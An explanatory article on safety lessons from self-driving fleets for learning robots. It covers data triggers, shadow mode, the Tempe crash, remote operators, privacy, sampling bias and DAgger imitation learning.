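# Safety lessons from self-driving fleets for robots that learn from their own deployment data

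## How self-driving cars and robots learn from their own fleets

Fleet learning means improving one shared model with data from many deployed machines, then sending the new version to all of them. For example, a robotaxi company collects recordings of awkward moments from its cars, retrains its driving software on them and installs the result across the fleet. Makers of humanoid and other general-purpose robots now do much the same. Elon Musk popularised the term in 2016 press releases about Tesla's Autopilot, according to *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), a Robohub post by Berkeley roboticists.

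Self-driving cars and robots that learn from fleet data both use a policy, the learned program that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. In a robotaxi, the policy is part of an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all of the driving, within stated limits, without a human driver. In newer robots, it is often an embodied foundation model, a large, broadly trained model that controls a physical machine across many tasks. One type, the vision-language-action model, takes images and instructions and outputs movements. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) dates the arrival of such policies to 2022 and 2023. In the earliest work it surveys, large models only helped a robot to see and to interpret requests, while hand-engineered software determined how it moved. A company can improve a learned policy by training it on more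 recordings, whereas a hand-written controller has to be reprogrammed.

### The loop

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Alphabet's robotaxi company improves its driving model with data from its own cars. The cars drive with the current model and record what happens. They cover millions of miles a week, far more than people could review, so a second model, the Critic, searches the logs for poor driving. Waymo then generates better ways of handling each flagged event and trains the driving model on those. The revised model is tested in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fault is gone, and it goes out to the cars only if it passes a safety review. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that feedback from riders and residents helps Waymo select the data, and that software labels it.

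Self-driving cars and robots that learn from their own fleets operate in a closed loop, meaning that a machine's actions change what it senses next, and so what data it gathers. A car that brakes late at junctions meets different traffic from one that brakes early, so it logs different events. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of good human driving. Its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in those recordings, so most of its raw data comes from situations that its own fleet helped to produce.

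Testing also has to account for how other traffic reacts to the new model. In an open-loop simulation, engineers replay a recording, and the surrounding traffic moves as it did originally, whatever the new model does. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react. If the new model brakes hard, the car behind has to brake too, and engineers can see whether fixing one hazard creates another.

Waymo's driving model, simulator and Critic share a weak point because all three derive from a single large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model handles an unusual arrangement of cones poorly, the car could misread the scene, the simulator could fail to generate it and the Critic could miss the error. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate validation layer on the car also compares each planned path with physical limits and traffic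 law, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that apply before the company deploys safety-relevant software updates.

For robots, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, wrote the loop down as an algorithm. In round *t* the robot works with the model from the previous round until something like battery life ends the session, and it brings back raw data. A curation step keeps only the examples with reliable labels, *D*ₜ, and adds them to the accumulated dataset 𝒟. Training then produces the next model:

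𝒟ₜ = 𝒟ₜ₋₁ ∪ *D*ₜ

FMₜ = FineTune(FM₀, 𝒟ₜ)

Each training round starts from FM₀, the original pretrained model, and uses more data than the last. Errors in one round's training therefore do not carry over directly into the next, but they can still affect it through the labels, which the previous round's model proposes.

The researchers ran this for two weeks on one wheeled robot with an arm, which photographed 2,103 shelves in the East Asia Library at Stanford. The model's accuracy at identifying books rose from 32.0% to 71.8%. This was easier than most robot work, partly because the software could check labels against an independent source, the library catalogue, and discard any that did not match well enough. The model also only had to learn to read, since the arm moved through heights that the programmers had set in advance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a working robot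 can gather useful pictures, but very little evidence that it can learn better handling from its own mistakes.

### A lane closure and a dropped part

On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane and entered an active construction zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, gives Waymo's diagnosis that the system had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults differ for the labelling step because a car that did not recognise the closure needs more examples of closures, while one that recognised it and drove in anyway needs examples of the right choice between two dangers.

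Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents, before it had a fix. The eventual update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo began installing the update on June 16 and had it on every car capable of driverless operation by June 29. NHTSA's document does not separate retraining from other software work, and the remedy also included changes outside the model, namely better handling of planned closures and more help from remote staff. Waymo filed the fix as a recall, which is a formal, publicly recorded correction of a safety defect.

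Waymo's fault in construction zones recurred after the full learning loop had run. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, after three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. Construction zones vary so much that a model can pass every test built from old failures and still misjudge a new layout.

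Suppose a humanoid robot in a factory is carrying metal brackets from a bin to a fixture and drops one. The cameras record the bracket leaving its hand. A remote worker then performs a takeover, which means a human takes control of the machine, on site or remotely. In this case, the worker uses teleoperation, or control from a distance, to pick up the bracket and finish the job. The robot logs that too.

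When a robot drops a metal part, the drop is easy to find in the data, but the cause may not be. The hand may have closed in the wrong place, the arm may have swung too fast, or the metal may have been oily. A worn finger pad, which would need replacing, would look much the same on camera. Unless the fingers measure force, the log may not contain enough information to identify the cause, and there is no catalogue to check a label against.

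Suppose the engineers decide that the problem was a poor grasp, and retrain the policy on successful grasps and on the remote worker's recovery. The new version may hold brackets better but crush plastic clips that the old one handled well. This is a regression, meaning that a behaviour that was acceptable in one version gets worse in the next. To catch it before release, the company needs a simulator that reproduces friction and bending accurately, as well as appearance. Once released, the new version also runs on robots at other sites, where the parts and lighting differ. Engineers call a difference between training conditions and conditions in use a distribution shift. Even the library robot encountered one on a day with unusually short shelves, when it needed twelve human interventions, probably because its lidar, a laser range sensor, gave noisier readings there.

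### Releases and live updates

Self-driving cars and robots both run a fixed policy in the field, and that policy changes only when the company trains and releases a new version. A policy could instead update itself while the robots work. A robot that dropped a bracket might then grip differently an hour later, and the rest of the fleet might copy the change before anyone had tested it.

Publicity for humanoids tends to obscure how their fleets learn. Brett Adcock, founder of the American robot maker Figure, said in 2025 that its robots would improve every day in the market and share what they learned with the whole fleet. Shimabukuro (2026), in *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids*, a commentary written with AI assistance, found no published evidence of any fleet whose robots synchronise in real time. Robots of the same model receive the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in versioned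 releases, and each robot runs its own copy. The cycle takes hours or days. Shimabukuro also relays an account of a mixed design, in which each robot computes a local update and a central system validates and merges the updates. This design keeps the release step if the company tests the merged model and not just the individual updates.

Engineers can test a release, compare it with its predecessor, try it on a few machines and withdraw it. If the policy keeps changing in the field, the robot is soon running a different version from the one that passed the test, and after an accident investigators must first establish which version it was running.

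### Who runs such fleets

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo says its vehicles had driven more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulators' data showing that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Its cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, but they can collect data equally well when empty.

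Tesla has a fleet of driverless taxis and a far larger fleet of customers' cars. According to company figures compared in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla's taxis drove 558,000 miles in their best week, while Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the second quarter. Tesla reported that by mid-2026 it had delivered 9.7 million cars in all and had 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, which on these cars is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run the best-known robotaxi services in China.

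Humanoid makers report their progress in other units, which makes comparison hard. According to Shimabukuro, Figure's robots sorted small packages for full eight-hour shifts in May 2026, and sorted more than 28,000 in a later 24-hour test. These runs demonstrate endurance but give little indication of how many robots work for customers on an ordinary day. Agility Robotics has its Digit robot in Amazon warehouses and updates the model with fleet data. 1X builds a humanoid for the home, Physical Intelligence develops general models for many kinds of robot, and AgiBot and Unitree are Chinese manufacturers with fast production schedules.

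Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is further behind than its publicity once suggested. Musk acknowledged in January 2026 that no Optimus robots were doing useful work in Tesla's factories. At the shareholder meeting in December, he predicted that Tesla would be making useful ones at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

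### How robots differ from cars

A self-driving car should touch nothing but the road, so nearly every impact is worth pulling from the logs. A robot has to touch things to do its work, and may do so thousands of times in a shift, so contact alone is a poor sign of a safety problem. Its software has to distinguish a firm grip from a trapped finger, and camera recordings can lack the force data needed to tell them apart.

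Stopping safely is also harder for a two-legged robot than for a car. A safe state is the condition a machine goes to when it cannot continue safely, such as a car stopped out of traffic. Cars do not always manage this well, and Waymo's have stopped at intersections during a power cut. But a stationary car stays upright, while a two-legged robot has to keep balancing to stand. If it cuts power to its motors, it may fall, along with whatever it is carrying. A robot on a stable wheeled base, like the one in the library, mostly avoids this problem.

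A machine's operating limits are the places, conditions and tasks it is approved for. The car industry calls them the operational design domain. A robotaxi company can define them with a map, a set of road types and a list of weather conditions, and it can remove freeways in a day. A household robot that accepts spoken requests has no such natural boundary. "Clear the table" might involve paper plates one evening and a carving knife and a lit candle the next.

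Self-driving cars also fail in public. Another driver filmed one of the incidents behind California's freeway ban, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic, and the video became popular. When a robot shoves someone in a kitchen or a warehouse, there may be no witness apart from the household or the employer, and the robot's recording shows the inside of someone's home or business. The company needs that recording to learn from the failure, but the people in it may have good reasons to refuse to share it.

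Who can act on a fault depends on who owns the machines. Waymo owned all 3,871 vehicles in its freeway recall, so it knew what software each one ran, could restrict them all and had no outside owners to notify. A factory that has bought its robots may want to choose when they update, or keep its data to itself. Customers can own the cars in a fleet too, as Tesla's do, and Tesla planned to sell the first few Cybercabs, its two-seat vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, in December 2026. Tesla staff currently move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and Musk said the software to let an owner do it was unfinished.

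### Whether the same principles carry over

Elon Musk thinks Tesla's approach to self-driving will carry over to its robot, Optimus. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Optimus would use the same chips as the cars and "the same basic principles", and called it "very much the same AI". A Tesla takes in about 1.5 gigabytes of video a second and puts out about two kilobytes of control commands. In his account, driving means compressing the video, discarding details such as the leaves on trees while keeping the pedestrians, and linking the result to the control commands. A robot does essentially the same thing but has more joints to control.

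Patel objected that a car has only a few controls and a robot has dozens. He added that Tesla had millions of hours of driving from customers who bought its cars to drive them, whereas nobody can collect data that way by deploying robots that do not work. Musk agreed that this was "an important limitation and difference from cars". His answer is an "Optimus Academy" of at least 10,000 robots, and perhaps 20,000 to 30,000, which would practise tasks on their own while millions of simulated robots did the same.

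Much of the research gives reasons to put more weight on the differences between self-driving cars and other robots. Psiris and colleagues list scarce data, bias towards particular robot bodies and unforeseen failure modes among the unsolved problems of robot foundation models. The Berkeley roboticists in Robohub are more hopeful about fleets, which they see as a way to get data that robotics lacks. But in their formal model, they assume that every robot has the same range of possible states and actions, and that only the surroundings vary. Robotaxis of one generation come close to meeting this assumption, but robots with different hands, tools and duties don't, so a correction learned on one may be useless or harmful on another.

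Musk's case is strongest for the training method, because the library experiment and Waymo's loop have the same structure. It is weaker on the data. An academy would give Tesla plenty of dropped parts to learn from, but only on tasks it chose, in rooms it built. Moving to customers' homes and factories would still be a distribution shift.

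## Collecting training data in the field under human supervision

A fleet records far more than its maker can use. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), described refining 500 years of driving, more than the company could ever store, down to the part worth training on. Most of the rest is dull highway driving. The company therefore has to choose what to keep, often on the car and within seconds. The people who supervise the machines also influence this choice, because their takeovers and notes mark many of the moments that reach the training set.

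### Triggers

A trigger is a rule or a small model that makes a machine save a recording. The simplest ones fire when the vehicle brakes hard or a human takes over. By 2021 Tesla had 221 hand-made triggers running on its cars, according to *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, the newsletter Dynamically Typed's summary of a talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work.

Rules about braking cannot find an object by its appearance. Around 2020, as *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* recounts, Tesla's software had trouble with stop signs half hidden by leaves, and drivers brake for those just as they do for any other stop sign. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, describes how to search for such objects with a whole fleet. Engineers collect a few hundred pictures of the object, say a loose tyre on the road.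 They feed the pictures through the driving network that the cars already run and train a small classifier on the output of one of its middle layers. The cars compute this layer anyway, so the classifier adds little work, and Tesla can send it to them without changing the driving software.

On the road, the classifier gives each image a score between −1 and 1. The car uploads the image if the score passes a threshold, such as 0.5, and certain other conditions are met. In one of the patent's examples, a car may save at most one capture every 30 minutes, and only after 20 minutes of driving, which reduces duplicates. Staff then discard the false positives and label the rest.

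A classifier trained on a few hundred tyres will miss some tyres at odd angles, and those images are the most useful for training the driving network. Karpathy's remedy is for the server to override the classifiers once enough cars have reported a tyre on a particular ramp, so that every car nearby sends images regardless of its own classifier's score. This works for objects that stay in place, but not for a brief event such as a cyclist wobbling, which is over before a second car arrives.

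A patent lists what a company might build, so it is weak evidence of what Tesla's cars run today. Elluswamy's October 2025 account is better evidence, and he listed much the same methods: explicit triggers, small networks aimed at particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened.

### Shadow mode and log mining

Comparing predictions with events goes back to shadow mode, in which a model runs without controlling the car while a person drives, and software compares the model's choices with the driver's. When Tesla announced shadow mode, it said it would use the system to gather statistics on false positives and false negatives, and so persuade customers and regulators that the system was safe (The Verge, *Tesla's new Autopilot will run in 'shadow mode'*, 2016).

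By 2019 shadow mode had become a way to collect training data. A forum post titled *Sure about that?* summarises Karpathy's example, a network that predicts whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in. A few seconds after each prediction, a program checks whether the car did. A wrong prediction can become a training example without anyone labelling it, because the later video shows what the car did. For one release in 2021, Tesla repeated a loop of this kind seven times and ended up with a million ten-second videos.

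Engineers can use later video to check whether a car cut in, but not whether the driver braked at the right moment. When the silent model would have braked and the driver did not, either may have been wrong, or both choices may have been fine. As with any open-loop replay, engineers also cannot tell how the car behind would have reacted to the braking. If the model would make the same mistake as the driver, such as passing a cyclist too closely, the software flags nothing. Shadow mode is still very safe, because the silent model does not control the car.

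Waymo's driverless cars have no driver to compare with, and the company searches its logs after the drive instead. In 2020 it described an internal tool called Content Search, which let engineers search its driving logs for objects much as people search a photo library. Waymo's *End-to-End Driving*, a public dataset for researchers, gives an idea of what such searches find. Its 4,000 segments include a flock of birds, a deer at night, a fallen scooter and a car driving against traffic at 70 mph. The Critic, Waymo's automatic reviewer, now does this work across the fleet. The clear advantage of searching afterwards is that engineers who think of a new question can search old drives for the answer, as long as the company has kept the logs. With triggers on the car, they can only search clips that an earlier trigger saved, or wait for the event to happen again.

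Tesla also keeps a library of past failures. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, showed a clip in which the car went too close to someone walking a dog at night. Tesla has the clip because the person in the car intervened, and it replays the scene with newer software to check that the car now gives more room.

### Labels

In 2021 Tesla employed its own labellers in the United States, according to CleanTechnica's *How Teslas Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021). Its networks already needed more labelled data than these people could supply, and Tesla was building an automatic labelling pipeline. Karpathy's version was to label the data with networks far too large and slow to run in a car, then have people correct the labels. An offline network can also use later frames of the video, so if a truck hides a pedestrian for a second,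 the next second of footage shows where the pedestrian went.

Some labels require judgement. For its public dataset, Waymo had human raters mark which trajectories they preferred, because the path the car took is not the only good one.

Automatic labelling can narrow the data unnoticed. The catalogue check that Grannen and colleagues used for their library robot guards against wrong labels, but it mostly rejects the photographs that the model read worst. Faded and half-hidden titles, the examples the model most needed, are therefore the most likely to be dropped.

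### Failures that set off no trigger

Every trigger depends on something noticeable, whether a jolt, a takeover, a disagreement or a familiar-looking object. A car that passes a cyclist with too little room may produce none of these. If the cyclist holds steady and the passenger is reading, the drive is recorded as uneventful.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cut-ins by other cars and 4,000 close passes of cyclists in one month, and collects data only when one of its cars brakes hard. Its cars nearly always brake for a cut-in but seldom for a close pass.

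| | Cut-ins | Close passes |
|---|---|---|
| Events on the road | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of events | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the trigger fires | 90% | 5% |
| Clips saved | 900 | 200 |
| Share of training set | 82% | 18% |
| Weight per clip | 1.11 | 20 |
| Weighted count | 1,000 | 4,000 |

An engineer who looked only at the saved clips would conclude that cut-ins were the fleet's main problem, even though close passes were four times as common. Reweighting can correct this by counting each saved clip 1/*p* times, where *p* is the probability that the trigger saves that event. Each event then contributes *p* × 1/*p* = 1 on average, so the weighted totals match the true totals on average. The company may still train on extra examples of some hazards, but it needs the true proportions to decide which ones and to know how often its cars make mistakes.

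Large weights make the result fragile because a single mislabelled close pass now counts as 20. A standard measure of effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 308 for these 1,100 clips, so they are roughly as informative as 308 equally weighted clips.

The company also has to estimate *p*, which it can't do from the trigger's clips alone. One way is to save a random 1% of all driving and have people review it. They should find around 40 close passes, about two of which the trigger would have caught. That gives an estimate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%, so the right weight could be anywhere from 6 to more than 160.

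A more serious problem arises when the trigger misses one kind of close pass entirely. Suppose the car braked in 400 of the 4,000 close passes and drove on without reacting in the other 3,600. The trigger catches half of the 400 and none of the rest. Its overall rate is still 5%, and the weighted total is still 4,000, but every clip shows a car that braked. Weighting cannot recover the 3,600 cases in which the car failed to react, because the trigger recorded no clips of them. They can only come from other recordings, such as the random sample, which should contain about 36 of them.

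Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has tried to automate the search for failures with an AI agent called Meteor. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that adding data and computing power alone is too slow a way to reach very low error rates on rare dangers, and that finding failures should be a separate job from fixing them. Meteor may well detect patterns that nobody wrote a trigger for, but it can only search existing recordings, so a fleet that uses such an agent still needs random samples.

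### The Tempe crash

Test fleets have long put a person in the driver's seat to prevent crashes and to note what the software gets wrong. On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car with an operator on board killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last seconds before the crash using the car's data.

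| Seconds before impact | What Uber's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected an unknown object, and the software predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
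| 1.5 | It went back to an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It settled on a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The suppression ended, a warning sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification, it dropped the object's tracking history, so it never detected that the woman was walking steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had driven enough to know about this hazard. Its cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers, and Uber trained its operators to expect them.

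Uber suppressed braking because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the car waited one second for the software to check the hazard or the operator to take over, without alerting the operator when that second began. It then braked if the permitted braking could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove, partly because the radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations with the factory system on and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

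This left the operator responsible for emergency braking, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and for five of the last six seconds. NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It blamed automation complacency, a well-documented effect in which people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. Supervisors therefore become less reliable as a fleet learns and fails less often.

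About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second person in its test cars. This "event tagger" had sat beside the driver and logged unusual behaviour on a laptop. A simpler tablet let one operator do both jobs, and Uber could put more cars on the road. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to record data, and nobody sat next to her to notice that she was using her phone. She last used the tablet 19 minutes before the crash. Uber's data doesn't show whether an operator tagged nothing because the car was driving well or because she was watching television.

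The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. The group that ran the cars had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras pointed at operators, but they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018. Uber therefore already had evidence of a general problem, which makes it hard to treat the crash as one person's lapse.

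Uber resumed testing that December with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. A new camera system alerted the driver and sent the supervisor a report whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. The second person and the camera matter most for data collection, because they give the company some assurance that somebody was watching when nothing was logged.

### Remote operators

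Companies that take the operator out of the car usually keep some people in a control room. Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote operator was driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move forward, and the onboard safety monitor asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury, as Electrek had reported in May. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. In May a car stopped on a dead-end road in Houston, and the operator guiding it out drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

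Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but an intervention that goes well produces no crash report. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so the three crashes could have come from fifty takeovers or fifty thousand. The reports do show that a person can take control of a stationary car, with time to look around, and still hit something. Electrek suggests network delay, a limited view and the lack of physical feel for the vehicle as reasons. These are plausible, but three short narratives are too few to confirm them.

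Waymo gives its remote staff less control. It told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that they offer guidance, which the car's software can accept or reject, and do not drive the cars. The one exception is a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

The difference also affects the training data. When a Tesla operator takes over, the log contains a human demonstration, which the company has to check before training on it because a model could learn to copy mistakes such as the route to the fence. Waymo's method produces advice and the car's response to it. This data is less detailed, but the driving software still controls every movement.

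### Robots under teleoperation

Waymo keeps remote staff off the controls, but most robot makers cannot do the same because they want demonstrations. Layla Yun, who works for the data-tools vendor Voxel51, argues that robotics needs to mine failures even more than driving does. A robot that grips a mug slightly wrong ends up in a position that no expert demonstrator would have reached, which makes its next move harder, and the errors build up. Physical Intelligence's Recap method collects data from those positions. The robot works until it makes a mistake, a teleoperator takes over and corrects it, and the company uses the recording in the next round of training.

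Yun advises keeping the parts of such an episode separate: the state before the error, the bad action, the moment of takeover, the recovery and what followed. Voxel51 sells software for this sort of work, but the advice is sound. A clip that starts at the takeover shows how to pick up a dropped bracket but not why it fell. The robot therefore needs to keep a running record of the last minute or so, including forces as well as video, and save it when somebody intervenes.

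Operator takeovers are still a trigger for collecting data, but they miss failures the operator doesn't notice. For example, a household robot that loads a knife into the dishwasher point up logs a success because it finished the chore, and nobody notices the mistake until someone reaches in. Developers can check a drive against traffic law and lane markings, but homes have few written rules, so reviewing random samples and giving residents an easy way to report problems matter more for household robots than for cars.

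When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it said that owners could book an employee to guide the robot remotely through chores it did not know, and that the robot would learn from those sessions. The employee does the same job as the Tesla operators, working through a camera and a network link, but in a home where the robot may be near children and hot pans. Waymo's 2 mph cap suggests that it would be sensible for the robot itself to enforce limits on speed and force whenever a remote person has control.

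Having one person supervise each robot is too expensive for a large fleet. Berkeley roboticists writing in Robohub propose that robots ask for help and that software assign people to the robots that need it most, with ten or more robots per person. They score the system by dividing the total reward the robots earn by the amount of human help they use. They tested it in simulation with 100 robots and ten "algorithmic humans", programs that simulated supervisors, and then with four real arms that pushed cubes while two people helped by keyboard. The two tests showed similar trends, but the simulated supervisors didn't get tired or distracted, and mistakes in pushing cubes don't harm anyone.

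If robots request help when they need it, nobody has to watch a screen or a road for hours in case something happens, as one person had to in Tempe. But this relies on the robot to detect when it is in trouble. A robot that is confident but wrong won't request help, and nobody will be watching it. Such a robot even improves the fleet's score because it uses no human help, unless the designers include the damage in their measure of reward.

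Waiting time also limits how many robots one person can supervise. If each of ten robots asks for help twice an hour, and each request takes two minutes, the supervisor is busy for 40 minutes in every hour. If requests arrive at random, about two in three will come while the supervisor is already busy. A robot holding something dangerous, such as a pan of hot oil, therefore needs a way to put it down safely without help.

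Requests for human help also tend to come in bunches, because robots running the same policy have the same weaknesses. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, notes that a power outage in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars. Waymo later said that cars facing dark traffic lights had sent a spike of requests for confirmation, which created a backlog. A robot company that staffs for the average hour will have too few people in the hour after a bad update.

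### Recordings of private life

In April 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The clips included crashes, road rage and a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had told customers that camera recordings stayed anonymous, but former employees said their software could show where a recording was made. Tesla's own staff shared these clips, so employing labellers in-house instead of sending the work abroad, as CleanTechnica had praised Tesla for doing, does not protect customers' privacy unless the company also restricts and logs who opens each clip.

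A similar scandal involved home robots. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that contract workers labelling images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had posted some of them on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot said that the robots were development models whose users had agreed to send in data, but those users probably did not expect strangers to post it.

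Companies' privacy promises vary in strength. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*, which covers its own data-gathering vehicles, says that Tesla does not combine the recordings with other data that would identify people, and that the vehicles cannot recognise faces. Keeping recordings anonymous is harder to promise indoors, where family photographs and post on the table can identify a household by themselves. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that a teleoperator could connect to NEO only with the owner's approval, that owners could mark areas as off limits, and that the software could blur people in the operator's view. These controls mainly cover the live session and don't settle how long 1X keeps a recording, who labels it, or whether a guest or a cleaner has any say.

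Requiring consent also brings back the problem of missing data. Households that refuse to share recordings contribute nothing to training, and they may differ from the rest, for example because they have small children or a resident who needs care. Reweighting can't make up for a kind of home from which the company has no recordings. Random recording is the best check on a trigger, but it is especially intrusive in a home because it would save moments that have nothing to do with the robot's work. Paid test households can give informed consent to it. That would give the company a reliable estimate of what its triggers miss in those homes and a rougher estimate for other homes.

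## Retraining on data the fleet produced itself

A company can use its labelled recordings to train a new policy. The simplest method is imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce what a skilled person did in each recorded situation. This works while the machine stays in situations like the recorded ones, but its own actions can take it out of them. If a car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it is in a position that good drivers rarely occupy, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer from there. Its next steering command is therefore likely to be worse, and the car may drift further.

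### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose a task takes *T* decisions, and each decision costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is a complete mistake. Let ε be the learner's average error rate in the situations that the expert reaches. A learner that only imitates can then run up an extra cost of order ε*T*². With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100:

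0.001 × 100² = 10

A policy that matches the expert on 99.9% of the recorded decisions could therefore get ten decisions in every hundred wrong once it is in control.

The bound assumes the policy never recovers from a mistake and gets every later decision wrong, which is the worst case. If errors are equally likely at every step, about one run in ten contains a mistake. On average it comes about halfway through and makes the remaining 50 or so decisions wrong, so the expected number of wrong decisions is about 5 per run. That number reaches 10 if all the errors fall on the first decision, which could be wrong in 10% of runs without raising the average error rate above 0.001. Each of those runs would get all 100 decisions wrong.

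Real machines usually do better, because a car that drifts a little can often correct itself. But engineers can't tell from accuracy on recordings whether a car will recover, because the recordings contain so few drifting cars.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's answer was to ask the expert about the situations that the learner itself reaches. They introduced their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works as follows:

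1. The expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. The policy attempts the task. In early rounds, the expert may make some of the decisions.
3. For every situation that comes up, the expert records the action they would have taken.
4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds and keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

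*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the mixture in step 2 as

πₜ = βₜπ* + (1 − βₜ)π̂ₜ

where π* is the expert, π̂ₜ is the current learner and βₜ is the expert's share of the decisions in round *t*. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) adds the condition that the average of these shares must shrink towards zero, so that the learner ends up choosing nearly all the situations. The main advantage, according to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), is that the expert teaches the learner to recover from its own past mistakes.

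The extra cost is now of order ε*T*, or 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. This requires mistakes that are easy to recover from and a "no-regret" training method, meaning one whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. If one mistake adds a cost of up to *u* even when the expert takes over immediately, the bound is roughly *u*ε*T*. A mistake that takes 20 decisions to repair raises the figure from 0.1 to 2, and one that ruins the whole task brings it back to 10. *u* is small for a car that drifts within its lane but large for a robot that drops a glass, because even an expert cannot undo the damage.

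The comparison between 10 and 0.1 also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε means something different in each case. For DAgger, ε is the error rate in the messier situations that the learner reaches, and reducing it to 0.001 takes more data.

DAgger's inventors tested it on a kart-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and a character-recognition benchmark. In the Mario test the expert was a planning program, which could choose an action for every frame. A person in a moving car would find this hard, since they would have to name a steering angle while the car did something else. Letting a poor policy keep driving to see where it ended up would also be dangerous. Robot makers therefore often use human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a variant in which a person takes over when they see a problem and the company trains the policy on what the person does next.

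### Takeovers hide what would have happened

When a safety driver takes the wheel, the recording can't show whether the car would have hit a cyclist or braked by itself half a second later. Treating every takeover as a crash avoided may make the policy too cautious, but discarding takeovers that look unnecessary may remove real near misses from the training data. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the takeover, if the simulator is accurate enough.

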